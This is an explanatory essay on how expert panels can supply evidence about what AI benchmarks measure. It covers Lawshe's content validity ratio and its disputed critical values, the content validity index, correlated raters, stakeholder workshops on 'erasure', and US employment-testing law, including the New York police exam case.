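# Expert analysis as evidence of what an AI benchmark measures

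## What experts are asked when a capability cannot be measured directly

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, researchers and regulators use to compare AI systems. They often read the score as a sign of a broader real-world ability that nobody has observed, called the target capability. Suppose a model outscores specialists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, where each item (a single question) describes an experiment that went wrong and the test-taker must explain why. The target capability might be helping someone in a laboratory, which the test does not measure directly.

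The obvious way to find out whether a model helps with laboratory work is to watch people use it at the bench. When nobody has done this, one substitute is to have subject-matter experts study a benchmark's questions and judge whether doing well on them bears on helping in a laboratory. These experts have trained or worked in the field the test covers, and they may know little about AI or testing. They are judging the benchmark's conceptual validity, which means whether what the questions demand gives good reason to think that scores bear on the target capability.

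### Why a direct measure is often missing

A direct measure tests the target capability itself, or something much closer to it than the benchmark tests. For help in a laboratory, it would be an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. In the 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti sketched a study that could settle whether a model can teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. Non-experts would try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. Righetti conceded that this exact test might be too impractical or unethical to run.

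Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a far smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with wet-lab experience, to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Groups of five are too small to rule out chance, and an expert helped participants who got stuck. The researchers also needed a procedure that beginners could not turn into a hazard, so they tested a stand-in for the work that worries people in biosecurity. Such studies can take months to plan and run, and by the time this one appeared, in December 2025, GPT-5 had been out for four months.

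That delay is common. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 studies from a single year and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the figures describe only those 40. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined many more papers and also found that the median paper tested models well behind the best ones available at the time of testing. The gap was about a third as large among the 746 papers that stated when the testing took place.

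Trials with people have their own problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners, who described models that change mid-study and participants whose skill with AI keeps shifting. The teams behind three of the 16 studies they discussed did not expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that people in the comparison group can use a commercial chatbot at home. Expert analysis of a benchmark avoids most of these problems. The questions stay the same when the model changes, so the analysis does not have to be repeated for every release.

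### Kinds of evidence about a score

Specialists in testing people developed most of the relevant vocabulary. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations issue jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. Validity is therefore a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same troubleshooting test could be valid for concluding that a model diagnoses written case descriptions well but invalid for concluding that it makes novices competent.

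Content evidence comes from studying the items. An experienced bench scientist reads the troubleshooting questions and considers whether they resemble faults that come up in practice and whether common kinds of fault are missing. Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with a direct measure, which testing specialists call a criterion, such as how much each model helps people at the bench. Researchers can also compare scores across tests. If the benchmark measures laboratory skill, its scores should correlate more closely with scores on other tests of laboratory skill than with scores on tests of something else.

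Criterion evidence is the most persuasive, and usually the hardest to get. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points to a circularity: anyone who already had a perfect measure of the ability would not need the benchmark. This overstates the problem a little, since a cheap benchmark that tracked an expensive trial would be well worth having, but somebody has to run the trial first. Correlation with other tests has a different weakness, which is that the comparison test may itself be invalid (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026).

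Content evidence is available as soon as the questions exist, but it doesn't show how a model answers them. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a coding benchmark with items taken from a popular tutorial site, where the top scorers turn out to be the models that trained on that site. A programmer reading the items might find them excellent, even though the scores would reflect memory.

Face validity is much weaker than content evidence. A test has face validity if it looks right at first glance to an untrained eye. A medical licensing exam looks like a test of being a doctor, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* observes that passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do. Only someone who knows the rest of the job can tell which part the exam tests.

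Construct validity is the broadest of these terms. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, and construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about that attribute. Conceptual validity is close to what testing specialists would call content evidence for construct validity, which is evidence drawn from the test items. Many theorists dislike the older label "content validity" because they hold that validity is a property of score interpretations, not of a test's contents. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, accept this reasoning but keep the label because practitioners understand it.

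### From a score to a claim

How much evidence a claim needs depends on how far it reaches beyond the test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is only that a model answers such questions accurately, the score is close to a direct measure, though someone still has to check that the questions cover the three subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings and formats. A claim about answering scientific questions in general needs more evidence, for instance that GPQA scores predict results on real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning needs evidence that the scores reflect reasoning and not specialised knowledge or memory, and Salaudeen and colleagues find that nobody has shown this.

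The laboratory claim lies far from its test as well. Getting from the score to the claim takes roughly five steps:

1. Define the capability. "Help in a laboratory" could mean saving an experienced researcher a week, or bringing a novice through a procedure that the novice has never seen. A field expert can say whether a definition makes sense, but the choice belongs to whoever will act on the answer. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which describes a tool for searching benchmarks, makes the related point that which facets of an ability matter depends on the stakeholder.
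2. List its parts. This needs a field expert. A novice has to notice that something is off, describe it, get a diagnosis and then carry out the remedy by hand. For occupations there is an established method, job analysis, which is a systematic study of the tasks in a job and the knowledge and skills they need.
3. Match the items to the parts. Field experts do this too, usually by rating each item for relevance, and formulas exist for combining their ratings. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts, with training for the task.
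4. Note what is missing. Coverage is how much of the target capability the items sample, and in what proportions. Nobody can see a gap by reading the items alone, so the expert has to hold them against the list of parts.
5. Judge whether the conditions of the test resemble real ones. Here the expert needs some idea of how people will use the model. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A written test that never mentions a particular machine would not catch this.

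Benchmarks can leave large gaps in coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, accounted for 61.6% of the coverage relevant to the regulation. Self-replication and evading human oversight received no coverage.

Scoring the answers and computing error margins do not require a field expert, but most of the judgment in the second, third and fourth steps does. According to the Stanford chapter, AI researchers often skip that judgment and build benchmarks from whatever data is convenient. Experts also disagree, and Klaus Beck (2020), who has studied how test developers use experts, finds that there is almost never a criterion for choosing between contradictory answers. Reviewers of tests therefore take an interest in procedure.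 Buros, an American centre that reviews published tests, asks test developers to say who sat on the expert panel and how they elicited its judgments.

### Why low and high scores carry different weight

If experts conclude that helping a novice requires, among other things, diagnosing faults from a written description, then a low score on a test of such diagnosis counts strongly against the capability. A high score shows only that the model meets this one requirement. The novice may still not know what to ask, or may be unable to follow correct advice for lack of tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Righetti's example is measuring out microlitres with a pipette without contaminating the tip. The essay calls this asymmetry between low and high scores a "weird one-directionality", because failure suggests that a model is probably safe but success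 leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous.

In the following invented example, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose half of all models have the capability, and all of these pass the test. Half of the models without the capability also pass, because the test doesn't cover what they lack. After a pass, the probability that a model has the capability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%, up from 50%. After a fail, it is zero. A pass is still evidence, but it is weaker when more incapable models would also pass. An expert who lists the requirements the test leaves out helps to estimate how many would.

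A low score shows that a model lacks the capability only if the tested skill is really required and the testers got the best out of the model. A model that fails at diagnosing might still be useful to a trained biologist who can do that part alone. If, in the example above, clumsy testing makes 30% of the models that should pass fail, a model that passes still has a 67% probability of having the capability, but one that fails now has a probability of about 32% instead of zero.

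Righetti cites a study by the research organisation FutureHouse in which models did far worse than PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but the researchers could use tools and the models could not. Readers often cannot check for such problems, since only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor examined disclose whether the testers had reasoning switched on. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers mostly leave out versions specially trained for a dangerous task in their own tests, and so underestimate the risk. These problems matter because safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, often rely on low scores. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the usual premise of these arguments is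 that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it.

### How benchmark authors argue for validity

The largest survey of current practice is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers filled in a questionnaire on what each benchmark claimed to measure and how.

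By the reviewers' count, 78.2% of the articles defined what they measured, and roughly half of those definitions were contested. The first figure is less reliable than it appears, because when two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, they agreed on whether an article gave a definition only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. They agreed 95% of the time on whether a task looked like a plausible test of its target (face validity). They agreed only 32% of the time on how closely the task resembled real use, though they could select several answers to that question, which makes exact agreement harder.

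Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. Some argued directly that their tasks came from real work, while others only suggested that their design captured what users want. About a third compared results with those on other benchmarks. The review also reports that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but this figure combines 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves with 23 that actually compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. Only those 23, about one benchmark in twenty, had anything like criterion evidence.

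Low scores can also mislead, because 21.1% of the benchmarks required a particular output format, and a model can have the ability being tested but get the format wrong. Coverage may also be limited, since 12.3% of the benchmarks took their items only from datasets that were easy to get.

The questionnaire had no question about whether a benchmark's developers had consulted experts in its subject, so the review gives no figure for expert involvement. The 29 reviewers were specialists in machine learning and language processing. They could judge whether an article included an argument for its benchmark's validity, but judging whether that argument was right would often take a physician or a biologist if the benchmark was in medicine or biology.

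## How a panel's ratings of test items become a number

When ten physicians review a medical benchmark, someone has to combine their opinions into a decision about each question. The best-known method comes from C. H. Lawshe, an industrial psychologist who worked on employment tests. Lawshe presented it at a small conference in October 1974 and published it the next year. US civil rights law had pressed employers to show that their hiring tests matched the job, and Lawshe warned that courts would settle what counted as evidence if professionals did not. The method later spread well beyond hiring. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) lists studies that used it for nursing care plans, internet stock trading and airport check-in kiosks.

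### Lawshe's ratio

The organiser chooses panellists who know the job and gives them a definition of the domain, meaning the range of work the test should sample. Each panellist independently rates every item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The organiser counts the "essential" votes, keeps the items that have enough of them, and drops or rewrites the others. For an AI benchmark, the domain would be the target capability. A panel on the laboratory troubleshooting test would read a description of what helping with bench work involves, then judge whether the skill each question tests is essential to it.

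Lawshe's content validity ratio (CVR) summarises the votes on one item:

CVR = (n_e - N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of panellists and n_e is the number who call the item essential. If 9 of 10 panellists do, the ratio is (9 - 5)/5 = 0.8. It is 1 when everyone votes "essential", 0 when exactly half do and -1 when nobody does. The formula only rescales the share of "essential" votes so that a positive number means a majority. It treats "useful" and "not necessary" as the same answer.

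A small majority can easily arise by luck, so Lawshe's paper included a table of minimum ratios, or critical values, calculated by his colleague Lowell Schipper. The values are based on how often each result would occur if every panellist voted by tossing a coin. With ten panellists, an item would get nine or more votes 1.1% of the time and eight or more 5.5% of the time. Lawshe wanted the chance of passing by luck to be no more than 5%, so the item needs nine votes.

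Neither Lawshe nor Schipper left a record of how they computed the table. The minimum falls as panels grow, except for an odd rise from 0.75 to 0.78 between eight and nine panellists. Wilson and colleagues suspected an error in calculation or typesetting. They recalculated the values with a smooth curve that approximates the coin-toss probabilities, and concluded that Lawshe had mislabelled the table, which was stricter than its label indicated. Under their new values, eight votes out of ten would be enough.

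Two years later, Ayre and Scally (2014) calculated the exact probabilities in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* and found that the original table was almost entirely correct. The rise at nine panellists is real, because votes come in whole numbers. The probability of getting at least seven votes out of eight by chance is 3.5%, which is below the 5% limit, but for seven out of nine it is 9.0%, so a panel of nine needs eight votes. Wilson and colleagues had approximated the vote counts with a smooth curve without making the necessary correction, and had misread a spreadsheet function's output by one vote. Ayre and Scally advise against using the 2012 values.

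| Panellists | Lawshe's minimum ratio | Votes needed (Lawshe; Ayre and Scally agree) | Votes needed (Wilson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 15 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 26 | 26 |

In these rows, the dispute changes the number of votes an item needs by one at most. A bigger problem is that beating a coin toss is a low standard for a large panel. With 40 panellists, an item passes even if 14 of them think it inessential. The threshold also depends on how chance is defined. If careless panellists picked at random among Lawshe's three answers instead of tossing a coin, seven votes out of ten would be enough to meet the 5% limit.

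Very small panels have the opposite problem. Four coins all come up heads 6.25% of the time, which is too often for even a unanimous panel of four to pass, so the published tables start at five. *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026), which describes a questionnaire for university teachers, used four human experts to review 43 draft items and added scores from an AI system. An AI system's scores probably shouldn't count as a fifth vote, because nobody knows how its mistakes relate to the experts' mistakes.

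### The content validity index and kappa

Health researchers often use a different statistic, the item-level content validity index. Panellists rate an item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. If five of six do, the index is 0.83.

Some of that agreement could be luck, and an adjusted kappa tries to remove it:

kappa = (index - P_c) / (1 - P_c)

P_c is the probability that exactly this many panellists would call the item relevant if each decided by tossing a coin. For five out of six, it is 6 × (1/2)^6, or 0.094. Kappa is then (0.833 - 0.094)/(1 - 0.094) = 0.82, close to the index of 0.83. For nine out of ten, P_c falls to 0.01, and kappa and the index both round to 0.90. A unanimous panel gets a kappa of 1 even if it has only two members, so the adjustment offers little protection against chance agreement in small panels, where it is most likely.

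The choice of statistic can also decide whether an item is kept. If five of six experts approve an item, its index of 0.83 is above the commonly used minimum of 0.78, but the item fails Lawshe's rule, which requires a panel of six to be unanimous. In practice, experts judge whether an item is relevant for the index and whether it is essential for Lawshe's rule, and they will probably call more items relevant than essential.

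Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) used both statistics in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*. Their panel rated criteria for judging the advice that generative AI gives in intensive care, such as whether it is accurate and whether it puts urgent problems first. Of 58 panellists, 42 voted. A criterion stayed in if at least 70% of voters (30 people) rated it "necessary" and its relevance index was at least 0.80. All six broad domains passed, with an average CVR of 0.79 and an average relevance index of 0.92. Three of the 24 narrower criteria failed, including one on planning the next steps in care that fell one vote short.

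Members of the steering committee that oversaw the framework also voted, so Yeh and colleagues repeated the calculation without their votes. The same three criteria failed on Lawshe's ratio, but two of the 21 that had originally passed now had a relevance index of 0.79, just under the minimum. The votes show that a group of mostly intensive care doctors finds these criteria important. Yeh and colleagues have not yet tested whether AI advice that scores well on them is better for patients.

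*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for designing second-language lessons and materials, used a far larger panel of 221 practitioners in 45 countries. On average, they rated its tasks 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity and its scoring criteria 4.18 for adequacy. How much these high ratings should reassure anyone depends on how the same people would have rated a poor benchmark, which the averages don't show.

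### How far a verdict should move belief

Suppose that experts endorse 90% of valid tests and 60% of invalid ones, and that a reader initially thinks a certain test has a 50% chance of being valid. Out of 100 such tests, 50 are valid, and the experts endorse 45 of those and 30 of the 50 invalid ones. An endorsed test therefore has a 45/75 chance of being valid, so the endorsement raises the reader's confidence only from 50% to 60%.

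Suppose also that experts report a missing essential part in 10% of valid tests and 50% of invalid ones. Out of the same 100 tests, they would report this problem in 5 valid tests and 25 invalid ones, so a test with such a report has a 5/30, or 17%, chance of being valid. If the organiser asks about missing parts and the experts find none, the chance is 45/70, or 64%, slightly higher than after an endorsement.

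The endorsement is weak evidence because experts also endorse many invalid tests, just as a pass is weak evidence when many incapable models also pass. If experts endorsed only 20% of invalid tests, their approval would raise a reader's confidence that a test is valid from 50% to 82%.

Adding experts helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Ten molecular biologists from similar doctoral programmes may all overlook something that any laboratory technician would have mentioned. If the errors of every two panellists correlate at r, then N ratings carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N - 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten ratings are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ratings. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and the total stays below two however many panellists are added.

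Changing who is on the panel would be better. If five biologists and five technicians make errors that correlate at 0.5 within each group but not between the groups, the ten are worth about 3.3 independent raters. Even a slight correlation matters in a big panel. At 0.05, the 221 ratings of L2-Bench would carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for that panel, whose members came from six professional groups and may well have varied more than most. In the intensive care study, the chair personally invited 60 potential panellists, and 25 of the 42 voters worked in Taiwan.

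Correlation between panellists' votes also makes the tables of critical values unreliable, because the coin-toss calculation behind them assumes that panellists vote independently. If ten panellists always voted the same way, their votes would be equivalent to a single coin toss, and half of all worthless items would get ten votes out of ten.

### Lenient panels, narrow definitions and unseen gaps

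Experts can be too lenient, because almost any sensible question about a field is relevant to some part of it, and a panellist who has volunteered to help may not want to reject a colleague's work. The organiser can check for leniency by planting decoys, items known to be irrelevant or to belong to a neighbouring subject. For example, a panel on laboratory troubleshooting might get several questions about the history of molecular biology. If the panel rates most of these essential, its approval of the real items is weak evidence that they are relevant.

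Decoys test only whether a panel can reject bad items. An organiser could test whether the panel can spot omissions by removing every question on an important part of the work, such as contamination, and seeing whether anyone notices.

The ratings also depend on the definition panellists are given. If the organiser defines laboratory help as diagnosing faults from written descriptions, experts could truthfully rate every troubleshooting question essential, giving each a CVR of 1. The ratings would give them no way to point out that a novice must also carry out the fix. Experts therefore need a chance to criticise the definition before they rate anything. Edgell and colleagues drew their list of 12 teaching competencies from five established professional frameworks and then had experts refine it. They left out whether AI-assisted teaching improves learning, so even perfect ratings could not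 support a claim about that.

Rating items one at a time makes gaps hard to see. Researchers typically ask experts whether the items are relevant but not whether they cover the whole construct, according to work by Spoto and colleagues cited in *Application of Justice-Oriented Content Validation to a Classroom Assessment Literacy Measure* (Zunino-Edelsberg, Welsh and colleagues). Dropping items based only on their ratings can make coverage worse. Suppose a troubleshooting test has a single question on contaminated cell cultures, and six of ten panellists call it essential. The question misses the CVR cutoff, so the organiser deletes it. The average CVR of the remaining items goes up, even though the test no longer covers contamination.

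Before dropping its three failed criteria, the intensive care committee considered whether the remaining ones covered the same content and decided that they did. This is a useful safeguard, but it relies on the committee's own judgment of the overlap.

Experts can also agree that an item is relevant while disagreeing about what it tests. One panellist may think it tests diagnosis while another thinks it tests knowledge of equipment. Their identical ratings would hide the disagreement, and the organiser would miscount how many items test each part of the capability. Organisers can address this by asking panellists to match each item to a part of the capability and say how certain they are. Written comments also help because they show why someone gave a low rating.

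Interviews can add detail that ratings lack. Zunino-Edelsberg and colleagues describe a study by St. Marie and colleagues, who were developing written scenarios to guide nurses in supporting patients with pain. Experts rated the scenarios, then discussed in interviews whether they were authentic and what information was missing or unnecessary. After revisions, the same experts rated them again. The average index for importance rose from 0.68 to 0.93, and the index for relevance rose from 0.93 to 0.96. Some of that rise may have come from experts who were pleased to see their suggestions adopted, so a new panel would have given a better comparison.

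A related problem arises when test developers keep revising items and having them re-rated until the numbers are acceptable. DeLuca and colleagues took a questionnaire on classroom assessment through three rounds and stopped when the indices were high enough. The revisions may well have improved it, but developers who stop at the first good result will sometimes have got that result by chance.

Zunino-Edelsberg and colleagues studied a questionnaire on how trainee teachers in Chile would assess pupils. They asked reviewers about the assumptions behind the questionnaire and how well its items matched the national teaching standards. The answers led them to refine their idea of equitable assessment and to change material that had inadvertently reinforced negative stereotypes about minority groups. If they had asked only about relevance, they could easily have missed the stereotypes, since a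 relevant item can still contain one.

### Workshops on "erasure"

Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, used discussion instead of ratings to check whether a definition of erasure was sound before anyone built a measuring instrument on it. Erasure is a harm that AI-generated text can do to social groups. Corvi and colleagues had defined it, roughly, as speech that disempowers a group by treating different people or experiences as more alike than they are, and had listed 12 patterns of it, such as denying that a group exists or playing down its suffering.

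The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants in all. The participants first gave examples from their own lives, before anyone had used the word "erasure". They then proposed definitions, wrote further examples and sorted sentences into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. They saw the definition by Corvi and colleagues only after these exercises. The workshops ended with longer scenarios about what AI systems might produce.

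Much of what participants said fitted the definition, but the sorting exercise showed that its boundaries were unclear. Participants thought that limiting an event to women was exclusion but not erasure. When the announcement also told trans women to make their own spaces, they called it erasure, because it denied that trans women are women. They also questioned whether a dominant group can be a target.

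The researchers identified four gaps. Participants considered it erasure to control a story by leaving things out, to give a group no credit for its cultural contributions, and to use labels that dismiss a speaker. They also described erasure that appears only across many outputs. In one scenario, a system asked for love stories kept writing about heterosexual couples. One such story was unremarkable, but a participant said it would be erasure if the system still made the same assumption after 100 prompts. A benchmark that scores each output separately would miss this, however highly a panel rated its items.

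The order of the activities mattered. Once participants saw the finished definition, they tended to say that it looked reasonable. They also agreed that patterns such as advocating exclusion belonged in it, although none of them had come up with an example. They may have recognised something they had overlooked, or they may simply have gone along with the handout. Nguyen and colleagues recommend holding the definition back at first, encouraging disagreement and asking directly what is missing.

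These participants only had to be adults with some experience of online media or AI, and were not subject-matter experts. That makes sense for a harm that ordinary people suffer, but it would not be enough for judging laboratory skills. The participants' examples did not cover several of the 12 patterns, and the researchers say that filling in the rest takes expertise. Not every suggestion belongs in the definition, either. Some participants wanted to include labels such as "anti-vaxxer", which refer to people's opinions and not to a marginalised group, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether to include them. The participants leaned liberal and all attended in one city. Nobody has yet built a measuring instrument from the revised definition to see whether it works better.

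A workshop doesn't produce a ratio that can be compared with a minimum. This may not matter much for gaps in a test's coverage, because counting votes is a poor way to judge them. If nine panellists are satisfied and the tenth points out that a troubleshooting test has no questions about contamination, the other nine can check the questions themselves.

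## Employment tests in US law: when expert analysis of content is enough

Lawshe devised the content validity ratio for employers who might have to defend their hiring tests in court. Much of that risk came from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or passing scores on IQ and mechanical aptitude tests for its best-paid departments. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet the requirement, as Paretti (2025) recounts in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer who uses a test with such an effect must show that it relates to the job, even if the employer never meant to discriminate. In 1991 Congress wrote this rule, known as disparate impact, into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

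An employer's best defence of a hiring test would be data showing that people with higher scores later do the job better. Employers often lack such data, because a new test has no track record and an employer who hires only those who pass never sees how the others would have done. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which let employers rely instead on expert study of a test's content under certain conditions. Anyone who bases a claim about an AI model on expert study of a benchmark faces much the same question of when that study is enough, with the target capability in place of the job.

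### What section 14C requires

The Guidelines recognise two kinds of evidence besides content evidence. Criterion evidence, for a hiring test, means data on performance at work. Construct evidence shows that a test measures a characteristic, such as intelligence, that matters for doing the job well. Construct evidence is the hardest of the three to gather, because it includes a study of how people perform.

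Section 14C covers content evidence. An employer who wants to rely on it has to do the following:

1. Analyse the job. The analysis lists the important work behaviours, says how important each one is, and describes what the work produces. If nobody can observe a behaviour directly, the analyst describes the parts of it that people can observe.
2. Choose what to test. The test should cover behaviours that are critical to the job or that make up most of it.
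3. Define each knowledge, skill or ability by its use at work. "Knows biology" would be too vague for a laboratory job. A definition that might pass is the information a technician needs to store samples correctly.
4. Link the questions to the work. They must be a representative sample of the knowledge or skill, and the job analysis must show that nobody could do some important part of the job without it. A test of a skill must also closely resemble something workers do or make.
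5. Compare the conditions. If the test is supposed to be a sample of the work, its setting, difficulty and complexity should be close to those of the workplace.

Section 14C sets no minimum for panel ratings such as Lawshe's. Even if ten experts rated every question essential, the employer would still need a job analysis to show what work the questions are essential for.

Employers who want to rank candidates by score, rather than just pass or fail them, must also show that higher scorers are likely to do better work. Content evidence is unsuitable for anything employees will learn on the job, because testing for it could exclude people who would have learned it soon after being hired.

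The most important exclusion for AI benchmarks is that content evidence cannot be the only or main support for a test that relies on inferences about mental processes. The Guidelines give intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership and spatial ability as examples of inferred traits.

### Why reading the questions cannot settle claims about traits

A typing test for typists requires hardly any inference from test scores to job performance. Candidates type during the test as they would at work, and the employer measures speed and errors both on the test and on the job. Someone who knows the job can check nearly everything that matters by looking at the test.

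Suppose a police department uses multiple-choice questions about street incidents to measure judgment. To predict job performance from the scores, the department has to assume that the questions require judgment and not just careful reading, that people who choose well on paper tend to judge well in general, that they still do so amid noise and danger, and that this makes them better at policing. If each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time. Experienced officers can say a lot about whether judgment matters in policing, and something about what the questions require. But they can't tell from reading the questions whether choices on paper predict choices on the street, because that depends on how people actually behave.

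The Guidelines' general principle is that the less a test resembles the work in its content, setting or results, the more its user needs other evidence. So a panel of molecular biologists could do a lot to support the claim that a model with a high score on a laboratory troubleshooting test can diagnose faults from written descriptions. The panel could do much less to support the claim that the model has good scientific judgment, even if every member rated the questions essential.

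Fairness gives US courts another reason for caution. Tests of general qualities often favour people familiar with the dominant culture, so an employer who uses one without data on job performance may perpetuate past discrimination. Circuit Judge Newman (1980) gave this reason in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission*, when a federal appeals court had to decide how strictly to apply section 14C to a police exam.

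### The New York police exam

On 30 June 1979, 36,797 people took a multiple-choice exam for jobs as New York City police officers. Among those who stated their race, 45.9% of white candidates passed, compared with 20.5% of Hispanic and 17% of Black candidates. Associations of Black and Hispanic officers sued. The city had no data on job performance and relied only on the exam's content to defend it.

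It had expected a challenge and prepared for one. Staff interviewed 49 officers and 49 supervisors and drew up a list of 71 tasks, which a panel of seven cut to 42. About 2,600 officers then rated the tasks for frequency, importance and time spent. Staff sorted the tasks into five groups, and a panel of officers for each group was supposed to work out which abilities its tasks required. Only one panel did so. The other four adopted its list of five abilities and assigned their own percentages.

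Combining these percentages with the task ratings produced a plan for 100 questions: 32 on following procedures, 30 on human relations, 15 on recalling facts, 14 on applying criminal law and 9 on filling out forms. Eleven officers wrote the questions, and many of these officers had not seen the list of tasks or the descriptions of the abilities. No specialist in testing took part, and nobody tried the questions on a sample of people before the exam.

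Newman drew five requirements from the Guidelines and applied them to the exam:

| Requirement | The court's view of the exam |
|---|---|
| A suitable job analysis | Adequate for the tasks, weaker on which abilities they need |
| Reasonable competence in building the test | Careful planning, haphazard question writing |
| Content related to the job | Met |
| Content representative of the job | Met to an adequate degree |
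| Scoring that usefully picks out better workers | Not met |

The 30 human relations questions are the most instructive failure. Each group began with a list of dos and don'ts, for example on dealing with someone who seems mentally ill, so that candidates would not need prior knowledge. Anyone who could apply written rules to a described situation could therefore answer correctly, even if they were terrible at judging people. The officers were probably right that the job requires skill with people, but these questions mostly tested the same ability as the questions on procedures and law. A panel asked only whether human relations skill is essential to policing would have said yes without noticing that the questions mostly tested something else.

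Newman did not think that omitting skill with people ruined the exam, because that skill is hard to test on paper and the abilities the exam did test were important. He also rejected the federal government's argument that a test must cover every ability a job needs in its proper proportion. He reasoned that this would be impossible, so a test-maker should cover the important aspects of the job that can feasibly be measured and avoid basing the test on something minor.

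The exam failed in court because of how the city used the scores. The police expected to need 12,000 passes to fill 4,000 jobs, so they set the pass mark at the score of the 12,000th-best candidate, 94 out of 100. They planned to hire in order of score, starting with the highest. More than 2,000 candidates had each of the scores from 92 to 97, so a single point could move someone past thousands of others.

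Differences that small are mostly noise. If a candidate has a 94% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the standard deviation of the score is √(100 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 2.4 points, and the same person could easily score anywhere from 89 to 99 on a similar exam. Doubling the number of questions would have cut the standard deviation to about 1.7 percentage points, still more than the one-point gaps the city was using.

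Newman concluded that content evidence may be good enough to separate clearly qualified candidates from clearly unqualified ones without being good enough to justify preferring a score of 98 to a 97. The city could have justified its pass mark with a professional estimate of how much ability the job requires, but it never asked for one. Readers of AI leaderboards can easily make the same mistake of relying on small score differences. A panel's finding that a benchmark's questions are relevant is no reason to think that a model one point ahead of another is more capable.

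### Where a skill becomes a trait

The trial judge in the police case had rejected all of the city's content evidence. The judge thought the exam tested traits, and that even if these were skills, recruits would learn them during five months at the police academy. Newman saw that this reasoning would invalidate nearly any test for a job with a training period, because anything general would count as a trait and recruits would learn anything specific in training.

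Specialists in testing had already questioned whether anyone could draw the line. Newman cites two 1977 articles in *Personnel Psychology*. In one, Tenopyr regarded content tests as tests of particular kinds of constructs. In the other, Ebel would count any ability as content if it shows in observable behaviour. Tenopyr's view has some merit, because even filling out a form takes attention and memory, which nobody can observe directly. If every skill involves unseen mental processes, a rule that bars content evidence for mental processes would seem to bar it for everything except the simplest physical tasks.

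Newman agreed that skills and traits lie on a continuum, from filling out forms to exercising judgment, and replaced the line with a sliding scale. The more abstract the ability, the stronger the content evidence has to be. For qualities like intelligence or common sense, which are no more relevant to one job than to another, an employer needs data on performance. For abilities between these extremes, content evidence is acceptable as long as the test-maker has chosen abilities no more abstract than the job requires.

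Newman treated knowledge separately. Testing whether applicants already know the police arrest form would be pointless because the academy teaches it, but it is reasonable to test whether they can fill out an unfamiliar form correctly, since those who can will probably benefit more from the training.

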